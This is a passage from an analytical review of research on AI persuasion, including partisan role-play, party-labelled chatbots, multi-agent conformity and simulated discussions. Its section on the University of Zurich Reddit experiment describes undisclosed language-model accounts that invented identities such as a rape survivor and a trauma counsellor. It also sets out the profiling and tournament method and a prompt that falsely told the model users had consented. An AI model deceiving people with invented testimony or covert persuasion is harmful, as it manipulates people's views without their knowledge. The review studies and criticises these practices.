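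Overall, a matching role gave no clear advantage over no role. It was 1.23 points more persuasive when the messages argued for a statement and 1.28 points less persuasive when they argued against it, but differences of this size would often arise by chance (P = 0.258 and P = 0.244). The matching role was slightly more persuasive than a mismatched one, by 1.71 points when arguing for a statement and 0.58 points when arguing against it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

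These overall figures mix left-wing and right-wing messages, because arguing "for" meant defending vaccine mandates as well as claiming that elections are rigged. The results for each issue are more informative. In this table, a positive number means that the first author named in the column heading was more persuasive, in points:

| Message | Matching role vs mismatched role | Matching role vs no role | Matching role vs consultants | No role vs consultants |
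|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.26* | 2.55 | 6.69* | 4.14* |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 | −2.44 | −1.58 | 0.86 |
| For deportations | 1.21 | 1.48 | 4.88* | 3.39 |
| Against deportations | −1.41 | −1.06 | −1.13 | −0.07 |
| For vaccine mandates | −0.34 | −0.34 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Against vaccine mandates | 3.69* | −0.33 | 5.94* | 6.27* |

The asterisks mark differences that were still significant after correcting for six comparisons. When researchers run many tests, some will look significant by chance, so the P value had to be below about 0.008, which is the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by six.

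A matching role was clearly more persuasive than a mismatched one on two of the six messages. Against vaccine mandates, however, GPT-4 did just as well with no role as with the matching one, so the mismatched role weakened the message rather than the matching role strengthening it. The matching role showed some sign of helping only on the claim that elections are rigged, and that difference (P = 0.024) was not significant after the correction. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the effect for "not rigged" as similar in size, but under their own coding the matching role was less persuasive there than no role. With only three texts for each combination, one unusually good text could also have produced some of these differences.

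With no role, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants, by 3.01 points when arguing for a statement and 2.35 points when arguing against. But all its clear wins came on right-wing messages, and all eight consultants were Democrats. On left-wing messages, where the consultants were arguing for their own side, GPT-4 roughly equalled them. The consultants' right-wing messages were about as long as their left-wing ones, so they did not obviously put less effort into them, but they may have been worse at arguing for positions they rejected. They were also working alone in an unfamiliar format, while a campaign team might spend weeks developing a message.

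Other researchers found a similar result with less specialised writers. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes three surveys by Stanford professor Robb Willer and his team on policies including a carbon tax and a public smoking ban. The AI messages were about as persuasive as the human ones to participants, who did not know who had written them. Participants thought the human messages worked through stories and personal experience, and the AI messages through logic and clearly presented facts.

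Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment were poor at recognizing that GPT-4's messages were written by AI. About 22% of guesses about those messages named an AI language model as the author, compared with 25% of guesses by people who had read only messages from human consultants.

### Why the role added so little

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-4 may not have captured what partisans really believe, so its Republicans did not sound Republican to readers. As evidence, they note that participants correctly identified the role's party only 46% of the time. Alternatively, post-training may have reduced each party to its most common view, so that GPT-4's writing was stereotyped and put readers off.

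The 46% is weak evidence for the first explanation, because the prompt forbade the model to reveal its party and each role argued for its own party's usual positions in only half of its messages. A reader who guessed from the position alone, assuming for example that anyone who claimed elections are rigged was a Republican, would have been right 50% of the time, which is about as well as the participants did. Even a perfect imitation of a Democrat could easily have produced the same figure if it had to argue that elections are rigged and couldn't mention its party.

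The second explanation fits the flattening that Santurkar and colleagues and Al Ali and colleagues found. But readers who could not tell which party a message came from probably didn't reject it as a caricature of that party, though stereotyped arguments may have been weak for other reasons. Messages in a matching role were about as persuasive as messages without a role, so all that needs explaining is why matching the role gave no advantage.

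A simpler explanation is that readers saw no party label, so the role could affect them only through the choice of words and arguments. GPT-4 may already have chosen good arguments without being told to think like a Republican. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded party labels because earlier research suggests that the labels themselves are persuasive. They acknowledge that real influence campaigns might use them and have larger effects.

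*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) did include party labels. The researchers asked 3,303 people in the United States and Britain to write a political opinion and their reasons for it, and a language model then wrote a counterargument. They randomly varied whether the counterargument used evidence or emotion, whether its tone was respectful, whether it showed willingness to compromise, and whether it signalled the participant's own party, another party or none.

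The party signal had no consistent effect on the quality of people's replies. A respectful tone raised the share of high-quality replies by nine percentage points and evidence raised it by six, while counterarguments with no party signal did slightly better than those from either party. Participants did notice the signal, as they were more likely to attack an opponent from another party and saw one from their own party as less extreme. But no counterargument changed their political attitudes. A recognisable party voice is therefore not enough to persuade people. The experiment cannot show whether it would strengthen a persuasive message, because none of the messages tested changed attitudes.

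### A chatbot that represents a party

In real conversations, it is hard to separate someone's party from their opinions, because a Democrat who talks with a Republican is usually also talking with someone who disagrees. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to separate the two in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and were told which party it represented.

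In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans took part in the first part of the experiment. Each chose a political issue and wrote at least 100 characters about it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 condensed this into one sentence, which participants could correct. Participants then rated their agreement with the sentence from 0 to 100 and estimated how much Democrats and Republicans would agree with it. They also rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100.

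A computer then assigned each participant to one of four versions of a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot represented either the participant's party or the opposing party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. After up to four exchanges, participants answered the same questions again. Kim and colleagues used the same-party chatbot that agreed with the participant as the baseline, because most political conversation takes place between people on the same side.

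Participants began 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Compared with the baseline, a chatbot simulating a member of the other party who agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.29 points, mainly because participants felt 4.27 points warmer towards the other party. A chatbot simulating a member of their own party who disagreed with them reduced the gap by 3.12 points, mostly because participants felt colder towards their own party. This second effect was clear among Democrats (5.05 points) but not among Republicans (1.04 points).

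A chatbot from the other party that disagreed with the participant also reduced the gap, by 3.02 points. The reduction was smaller and no longer significant among participants who correctly noticed whether their chatbot agreed with them. Many participants didn't notice, perhaps because the chatbots were prompted to stay respectful. Only 54% of those with a disagreeing chatbot from their own party said it had mostly disagreed.

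The best test of the voice's effect is the comparison between the two chatbots that agreed with the participant. Both supported the same opinion, but they had different party labels and used the arguments the model generated to suit each party. These differences changed people's feelings by several points. However, every group had a conversation, so part of the difference may have arisen because the baseline chatbot made participants more partisan. If so, the other chatbots reduced hostility by less than the reported figures.

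The conversations did not change participants' positions overall. In exploratory comparisons, people who discussed a topic other than the economy became 2.8 points less extreme after their own party's chatbot disagreed with them, while people who discussed the economy became 3.6 points more extreme after the other party's chatbot agreed with them. These opposite shifts cancel out in the average. They are weak evidence because the team had not planned the comparisons to test a prediction about either subgroup.

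At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants completed a second survey, which the team presented as unrelated to the first. The effects on warmth had disappeared. After correction for multiple tests, only one effect on the main measures remained: people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as 3.89 points further from their party on the issue than the baseline group did.

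Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, did find changes in people's positions. In two experiments with 1,035 participants, chatbots argued against each person's most polarised views in a variety of styles, and these views became less polarised. The contrast suggests that the counterargument matters more for people's own positions than the party label does, but the studies differed in too many other ways to establish this.

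### When people think AI wrote the opposing case

Removing the human speaker may also make people more willing to listen. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, showed people a message that contradicted their opinion and varied only the stated author. In Walsh's article, Tormala, a Stanford marketing professor, says people often dismiss a human opponent as uninformed, biased and trying to win an argument.

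Across four experiments with more than 2,000 people in total, participants thought the AI was less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than a human author. For a message about universal healthcare, this held whether the supposed human author was another participant or an expert on the subject. The gap in perceived persuasive intent was larger with the expert (5.26 for ChatGPT against 6.54) than with the participant (5.17 against 5.59).

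In an experiment on vaccination, people were more receptive to a message, and more willing to share it and look for more information, when they thought it came from Google's Bard chatbot rather than a social media influencer. In an experiment on gun control, participants read a message attributed to either Google's PaLM 2 model or an advocacy group. Those who thought the AI had written it rated their feelings towards the opposing side at 40.5, compared with 36.0 for the others.

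The human authors were an influencer and an advocacy group. Both have obvious reasons to push a view, so the results do not show that people would prefer AI to a doctor or friend they trust. Most of the outcomes also measured willingness to listen rather than changes of mind. The published version, *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views*, describes the evidence on attitude change as preliminary.

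Experiments that measured persuasion directly did not find an advantage for AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, support for a policy rose 1 point less when a label named AI as the author than when it named a human, but the difference was not statistically significant. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a 554-person study by Ballot and colleagues in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The reduction was larger when participants thought they were talking with a human.

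A party role may also weaken the impression of neutrality that makes people receptive to AI. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants trusted AI more after talking with the chatbot that shared their party and agreed with them than after talking with any of the other three. The gap was largest when the chatbot's opinion did not fit its party. This is only indirect evidence, because every chatbot in the experiment had a party.

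### Whether a simulated partisan is evidence about real ones

Participants in that experiment treated the chatbot as evidence of what its party thought. After a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, they placed that party 11.3 points closer to their own position than the baseline group did. But researchers had assigned the chatbot's position at random, so it contained no information about what real members of the party thought. The new estimates may still have been more accurate, because people often exaggerate how extreme and uniform the other party is. A chatbot that agreed with everyone would move such estimates in the right direction even when its claim about the party was false.

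The participants were also poor judges of how accurate the imitations were. They rated the chatbots as accurate when the chatbots' opinions fitted the party stereotype, and below the middle of the scale when they did not. Judging by stereotype favours a caricature over a real but unusual party member, such as a Republican who supports gun control. Simulated partisans already tend towards stereotypes, so a reader's sense that one sounds authentic is weak evidence that it is accurate.

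A simulated partisan can be a reasonable guide to which side of an issue most of a party supports. It is a much worse guide to how many members disagree, or how strongly, because flattening removes that information. It is also unreliable for testing what would change partisans' minds. In 1,080 simulated conversations between characters with different personalities, Al Ali and colleagues found some of the patterns that theories of persuasion predict, but the characters changed their beliefs more than real people do. A campaign that tested its messages on them would overestimate how well the messages worked.

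Better simulations may be possible. Kang gave base models longer life stories, written as interviews, and used a second model to discard inconsistent ones. The resulting characters misjudged the other party in some of the ways real partisans do, including holding exaggerated beliefs about what the other side thinks of them. Characters made with a related method favoured their own party in games about sharing money, as human players do. These tests are harder than matching a party's average opinion because the characters must also reproduce partisans' mistakes.

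Kang could recognise these successes because he had human results to compare them with. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot what a Republican would say about deportations usually has only the reply. Asking ten more times won't show them how much Republicans disagree with one another, because every reply comes from the same model, which tends to understate the disagreement.

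## Invented people on Reddit: the University of Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView that posted comments written by language models, without disclosing this. People on this Reddit forum, which has almost four million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Unlike the people who read GPT-4's partisan messages or talked with a chatbot that represented a party, the forum's members had not agreed to take part in research. The team gave some of the accounts invented identities, including those of a trauma counsellor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

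The team later decided not to publish the study, so its results come from an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which circulated in 2025. In it, the team claimed that its AI comments persuaded people three to six times as often as human comments did.

### How the accounts chose their replies

On this forum, when a reply makes the original poster reconsider or modify a view, the poster awards it a "delta", after the mathematical symbol for change. Direct replies to a post must challenge at least one part of it, so they are all attempts to persuade.

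The team's software filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, when the oldest model's training data ended. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model used up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments to predict the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The writing models could use these predictions in their replies. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on past comments that had earned deltas. The other two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

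For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies. A language model compared them in pairs in a four-round knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The winner was posted after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes. Because of this selection, the replies that forum members saw were not typical AI replies.

### Where "three to six times" comes from

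The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The team dropped 583 of these because they had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478 for the analysis.

| Author of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 0.180 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 6.7 |
| AI, generic | 0.168 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 6.2 |
| AI, community-aligned | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 3.3 |
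| Human members | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 1 |

The multiples in the last column range from 3.3 to 6.7. Rounding the rates to two decimal places first changes these to 3 (0.09 ÷ 0.03) and 6 (0.18 ÷ 0.03). The multiples are large partly because the human rate is so low. Even among the personalised replies, more than four in five earned no delta.

The Decoder gives larger totals for the same accounts, 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That is a rate of 7.7%, but it isn't comparable with the rates in the table, because it covers far more comments than the 478 observations the team analysed.

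The data don't support The Decoder's further claim that the personalised AI was the most persuasive. Its rate was only 1.2 percentage points above the generic one, and if the three groups were about equal in size, with some 159 posts each, the margin of error around this difference is about 8 points either way. Profiling the posters may have raised the rate by several points or had no effect.

### Comparing the accounts with human members

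The experiment randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but not to AI or human replies, so the comparison with people is observational. It also compares AI replies that each won a 16-way tournament with the average of all direct human replies, including those from members who wrote one sentence and nothing more.

The team partly addressed this by comparing the accounts with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised replies had a higher delta rate than 99% of these members, and than 98% of a smaller group of "experts" who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The generic replies did almost as well, while the community-aligned ones beat 88% of the active members and 75% of the experts. Casual commenters therefore don't explain the whole gap. Because early replies may get more attention, the team also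 adjusted for how soon each comment appeared, and the results held. The comparison with members is still imperfect, because people choose which posts to answer, and their records come from an earlier period and different posts.

The missing posts are a bigger problem, because they disappeared after the AI had replied. If posters who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. If, at the extreme, none of the 583 missing posts would have produced a delta, and each condition lost the same proportion of posts, the personalised rate would be 0.180 × 478 ÷ 1,061, or 0.081. The generic rate would be 0.076 and the community-aligned rate 0.041. The AI's advantage would fall from "three to six times" to one and a half to three times. The missing posts could account for much of the advantage, but probably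 not all of it.

It is also unclear how much opinion change a delta represents. In a sample discussion in the abstract, the poster thanks a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, and awards a delta. The delta may reflect a real change of mind, a small concession, or courtesy to a stranger who made an effort. The team did not ask posters to rate their opinions before and after, so the delta rates cannot be converted into points on an opinion scale. The team also did not check whether any change lasted. The delta rates exclude people who read the comments but did not start the discussion.

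Deltas awarded to human commenters have the same weaknesses, so the comparison with the AI is less affected than the claim that opinions changed. The weaknesses would still distort the comparison if the AI was better at getting people to thank it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments, which the forum's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. About 93% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the other person, but 73% also conceded or agreed with something. A poster may find it easier to award a delta to an opponent who has already conceded a point.

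Alpert and Adams add in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (2025) that the team did not control for bots among the posters, so language models may sometimes have been persuading other language models. They don't estimate how often this happened, and it would have to be common to explain a gap of this size.

### Experience that nobody had

The invented identities caused the most anger, and the experiment offers no way to measure their effect. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a prompt from the team's planning document. In it, the team told the model not to deceive anyone or lie about facts, but also that it was "allowed to make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". These instructions are hard to reconcile, because a claim to have survived an assault is a claim about a real event. The team also told the model to adapt its strategy to the tone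 of the other person's opinion. The model therefore determined when to invent a person, and the tournament then determined whether that version was posted.

As a result, the identities were tied to particular subjects. The account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape commented on a post about sexual violence against men. Another, which claimed to have been a surrogate mother, argued against a ban on paid surrogacy. If comments like these earned more deltas than others, the reason might be the identity, the argument, or people's greater willingness to reconsider some subjects than others. The released archive does not record which model or condition produced each comment, so nobody can make even this rough comparison by condition.

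Invented identities were common in the archived comments. Jaidka and Ahmed found a first-person claim to some identity in 42.9% of the comments and an appeal to personal experience in 64.7%. Only 3.9% appealed to formal qualifications or professional expertise. These figures are approximate because a language model labelled the comments, though Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. Their definition of identity was also broad and included ordinary claims, such as having a certain job.

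The Reddit accounts claimed identities and used them as evidence, unlike the unlabelled partisan roles that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, which gave no clear advantage. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that wrote "I work at a domestic violence shelter, and I've seen firsthand" before describing the harm done by setting men against women. Readers can check a statistic or look for gaps in an argument, but they have to take this kind of testimony on trust, and it is false if the speaker doesn't exist.

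The team did not test the same replies with and without their biographies. The accounts' comments also differed from human ones in ways unrelated to identity. Jaidka and Ahmed report that about three-quarters referred to outside sources such as laws and research, whereas earlier studies of the forum found that most human counterarguments made no appeal to authority. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), paid raters strongly preferred AI-written arguments to human comments from the same forum that had changed someone's opinion. This result makes it plausible that the writing itself explains part of the accounts' success, although people can like an argument without being persuaded by it.

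### The version trained on the forum's own successes

The community-aligned model, which learned to write like a regular member from comments that had won deltas, earned deltas about half as often as the generic models. Because posts were randomly assigned to these conditions, this comparison is better evidence than the one with human members, but it is still imprecise. Assuming equal group sizes, the gap between the generic and community-aligned rates is 7.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7.3 points.

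The result is evidence against the idea that the AI did well because it had learned to write like the forum's users. But the fine-tuned condition differed in more than style, so the result doesn't show that fitting in is useless. That condition used one model instead of a mixture of three, and fine-tuning on forum comments may have made the model's arguments worse while making its tone more familiar. Each comment that won a delta had also responded to one person's particular opinion, and a model can copy the comment's length and phrasing without finding an equally good objection to the next post.

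The result also does not show that invented identities were ineffective. Members who earn deltas often draw on their own lives, so a model trained on their comments could have learned to invent experiences more often than the others did, but it could also have done so less often. We cannot tell without labels for the conditions.

### Consent, and what happened afterwards

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. In their announcement, preserved as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators wrote that the forum already banned undisclosed AI and that they would have refused permission. They objected that the team had profiled members without their consent. They also wrote that the team had switched from the values-based arguments in its ethics application to personalised and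 fine-tuned ones without going back to the ethics commission. They considered the study unnecessary because OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving its members.

The moderators did not oppose all research, and one told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask beforehand (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). In the same report, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said the forum as a whole could be harmed, because members who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part in good faith.

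The researchers replied that they had reviewed every comment, that members of this forum ask for arguments against their own views, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, because platforms need to know what malicious users could do with the same technology. They also maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to a magazine report in the AI Incident Database. However, The Decoder describes a comment from one of the accounts arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

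The argument against disclosure is partly right, since people may well respond differently to a labelled bot. But it justifies at most hiding that a bot wrote the comments, and the team could have posted the models' arguments anonymously without posing as rape survivors. It also doesn't explain the false statement in the profiling prompt. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the team told the model the users had given informed consent. The defence from scientific value is weakest for the invented identities, because the team used them to deceive people without designing the experiment to test their effect.

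The university's position changed. Its ethics commission first told the moderators that it had formally warned the principal investigator. It added that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The university then told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the team did not follow it. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers.

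Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. According to Alpert and Adams, it had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts by the time the moderators went public. The team claimed that members never raised suspicions about AI, but the company itself had caught many of the accounts.

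Within days of the announcement, the researchers decided not to publish, and they later issued a "full and deeply felt apology". The university began an internal investigation. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal inquiry. As of December 2026, neither the university's investigation nor Reddit's legal demands appear to have had a public outcome.

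## Several chatbots that agree with each other

The Zurich team's software chose one reply for each Reddit post, so a forum member met one invented person at a time. It could just as easily have posted five replies under five names. Five strangers who make the same objection are harder to dismiss than one, because their agreement seems to show that the post is wrong and makes it uncomfortable to go on disagreeing. A language model can supply such a group at almost no cost, either as disguised accounts or as an openly labelled panel of chatbots.

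### Why people follow a group, and when they should

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for moving towards a group's opinion. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence. If four colleagues remember that a meeting starts at ten, it probably does. Normative influence means going along with others to meet their expectations or avoid standing out, whether or not they are right. Deutsch and Gerard drew this distinction in 1955. A few years earlier, Solomon Asch had asked people to compare the lengths of lines in a room where everyone else was secretly working for him and gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group on about 32% of those trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). The right answer was easy to see, so a wish to fit in probably explains much of their conformity.

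Informational influence is often sensible, provided that the others reached their opinions separately. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the correct answer to a question, and that any one source gets such questions right 70% of the time. If one source answers "yes", the probability that "yes" is correct is 0.7. If five sources that make their mistakes independently all answer "yes", it is much higher:

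P(yes is correct | five answer yes) = 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.1681 / (0.1681 + 0.0024) = 0.986

If four of the five chatbots only repeat the first, they will answer "yes" whenever it does, including when it is wrong. Their answers add no evidence, so the probability stays at 0.7.

| Source of the five "yes" answers | Probability that "yes" is correct |
|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 98.6% |
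| One source repeated five times | 70% |
| An even chance of either | 74% |

The last row shows that a suspicion of copying greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. A listener who thinks the five are as likely to be copies as independent witnesses should be only slightly more confident than after hearing one of them.

Five chatbots that run on one model get their facts from the same network, so a mistake that the model learned in training will tend to turn up in all five. Giving them different names and professions doesn't change this. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that each person in a human group is a separate source of knowledge, but anyone can set up several chatbots on the same data. Since a program draws each word at random, five fresh runs could have disagreed. Their agreement therefore shows that the model leans strongly towards an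 answer, but not that the answer is right. If whoever set up the chatbots told all five to argue for "yes", their agreement is no evidence, because they would have argued for "yes" in any case. Their arguments may still be good, but dividing an argument among five speakers doesn't make it stronger.

Normative influence, the pressure to fit in with a group, doesn't depend on the group's members being independent of each other. Someone may know that five chatbots are the same program and still feel awkward about being the only one who disagrees.

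### The same arguments from one, three or five chatbots

Song and colleagues tested whether the number of speakers matters when the arguments stay the same. They randomly assigned people to talk with one, three or five chatbots and analysed the answers of 94 participants. Everyone knew they were talking to AI. Each participant discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The chatbots agreed with the participant on one question and disagreed on the other.

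The team wrote the arguments in advance. Either one agent presented all of them in order, or three or five agents took turns presenting them. GPT-4 added only brief acknowledgements and follow-up questions. Before and after the conversations, participants answered five questions about each topic on a scale from 1 to 6, and the team calculated how far participants' opinions had moved towards the agents' position.

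Participants who talked with three agents that disagreed with them moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' position, while those who talked with one such agent moved an average of 0.16 points away from it. The difference of 0.67 points (margin of error about ±0.45) is about 13% of the length of the scale. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. Three agents shifted opinions more than one did on video games, but the number of agents made no detectable difference on self-driving cars.

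| | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Said that disagreeing agents had changed their opinion to some extent | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Found the disagreeing agents' arguments convincing | 32% | 27% | 36% |
| Average move towards the extremes after agents agreed with them (points) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The first row represents one, four and six people. A questionnaire gave a similar result. On a seven-point scale, participants' ratings of the pressure they felt averaged about 3.8 with five agents and 3.0 with one. Participants did not find the arguments more convincing when more agents presented them, and their ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly between the groups. They seem to have discounted the agents' agreement, much as they should according to the probability example, but some still felt pressured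 by it. One participant compared the five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of".

The last row covers the question on which the agents took the participant's side. Opinions became more extreme with five agents than with three, but neither group differed significantly from the one-agent group. This is poor evidence that several supportive agents make opinions more extreme than a single one does.

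The arguments were the same in every condition, but when there were several agents, they also praised one another's points. Participants recalled the chatbot that hosted the discussion remarking that the others all agreed, and one participant said this made them feel like an outsider "for a split second". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of these displays of agreement.

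Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents pushed too hard and made participants defend their freedom to choose, which psychologists call reactance. They did not measure reactance, and the lack of a significant shift among 30 people is not evidence of a backlash. The five-agent group was the most likely to report some change of opinion. Its members were also about seven years younger on average than those in the other two groups, and in some of the team's analyses younger people were easier to influence. With only about 30 people in each group and many comparisons, chance could have produced several of these results. The team did not follow participants up after the session, and had no control group that went without a discussion. The increase in felt pressure is the more dependable finding, since it appeared on both topics. A larger experiment is still needed to test whether three agents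 persuade better than one.

### When agents make up part of the group

Song's participants each faced the agents alone. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents together in groups of 24 and varied the proportions. The people, recruited from universities in China, knew that a partner could be an AI but not whether any given partner was.

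They had to describe a tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the members at random, and each partner wrote one English sentence about the same figure without seeing the other's. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned the human members more money. The agents ran on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that can process images.

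To measure consensus, the team converted each member's last sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the average similarity between members. Identical sentences would score 1. It also measured how far the people and the agents had each moved towards the other group's original way of describing the figure.

| Agents in the group | People in the group | Final consensus | Which side moved further |
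|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | No clear difference |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | People |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | People |

Once agents made up a third of the group, people moved further towards the agents than the agents moved towards people. But groups that were a third or half agents failed to settle on a description, and agents led a group to a strong consensus only when they made up three-quarters of it. The lasting words included "rabbit" and "sit" where people led, and "triangle" and "asymmetrical" where agents led.

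The agents were influential partly because they were copies of the same model. Before anyone had interacted, the agents' sentences were much more alike than the people's, and the agents changed their wording less as the game went on. Sixteen people may see a rabbit, a dancer or a boat in the same figure, while eight copies of a model mostly see the same thing. Because the agents share their training, their agreement is poor evidence, but it helps them sway the group. In another group with the same number of agents, a smaller and less consistent Qwen model had less influence.

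After the game, each person reviewed nine of their own exchanges, guessed whether the partner had been a human or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Allowing for other differences between the descriptions, people were about half a point less willing when they suspected an AI. They were more willing when the wording was close to what the rest of the group was using. In the group with 18 agents, people were instead 0.88 points more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI, but that group had only six people. Those six also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did, so they seem to have used the common wording without liking it much.

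Chen and colleagues appear to have run only one group for each proportion of agents, judging by the numbers of participants. Members influence one another for 40 rounds, so a group of 24 is closer to one observation than to 24, and another group with eight agents might have settled quickly. One-third and three-quarters therefore describe what happened in particular groups and are not known to be thresholds.

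Agreeing on a description also differs from agreeing on a political question. People start the game with no opinion about a tangram, no single description is correct, and the game pays them to match. Someone who opposes deportations usually has reasons and friends who share them, and loses nothing by continuing to disagree. The closest political parallel is vocabulary, such as whether a forum comes to say "death tax" or "estate tax". The experiment makes it plausible that agents could shift the words a group uses, but it provides little evidence about whether they could shift its votes. Chen and colleagues also urge caution about applying the results elsewhere.

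### Why simulated discussions end in agreement

A user can also ask one chatbot to write a discussion among several characters. If the characters gradually come to agree, the discussion looks as though it has settled something.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated discussions with real ones. The researchers put 2,832 Americans into 708 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 controversial statements. Participants privately rated their agreement from −2.5 to 2.5. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short post and then chatted with a different member of their group. At the end, they privately rated their agreement again. Language models then played "digital twins" of the participants and repeated the discussions. Each twin received its participant's demographic details, first rating, reasons and first post.

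The measure of convergence is the change in the standard deviation of a group's opinions. If four members start at −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 and end at −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation falls from 1.8 to 0.5. On average, the standard deviation hardly changed in the human groups, in either the public posts or the private ratings, but it fell substantially in the simulated groups of twins.

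This comparison used seven statements on which there is a scientific consensus, such as the claim that the planets' positions at birth influence personality. Some of the convergence may therefore come from models gradually falling out of character, as when a model playing a believer in astrology goes back to answering as a well-informed assistant. Mistakes also built up as the simulations ran. Every model's messages stayed closer to the person's opinions when it continued a real conversation than when it generated the whole discussion. Further training on the human messages brought one small Llama model much closer to the human pattern, so language models do not inevitably agree early.

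Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found a similar tendency on immigration and on oil and fuel. They had 12 openly available models play 341 participants from an earlier study, using the participants' demographic details and personality scores. Each simulated participant rated a statement, saw the ratings and reasons that the real participant had seen from others, and rated it again. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the change in rating and the gap between the first rating and the average of the others' ratings. A correlation of 0 would mean that the others had no consistent pull. It was about 0.32 for the people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly for eight. The simulated participants saw the others' ratings only once, so the study doesn't show how a whole discussion develops.

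How much models conform to a group depends on the task. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models filled in missing words after reading a made-up consensus answer. On average, they conformed more as the number of supposed other participants rose to five, with little change between five and ten. But in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models asked a plain perceptual question ignored a unanimous wrong majority. When the prompt named the experiment, two Llama models still ignored the majority, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B began to conform. In some replies, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it. The role-play account would predict something like this shift, since a prompt that names a famous study of conformity describes a scene in which people conform.

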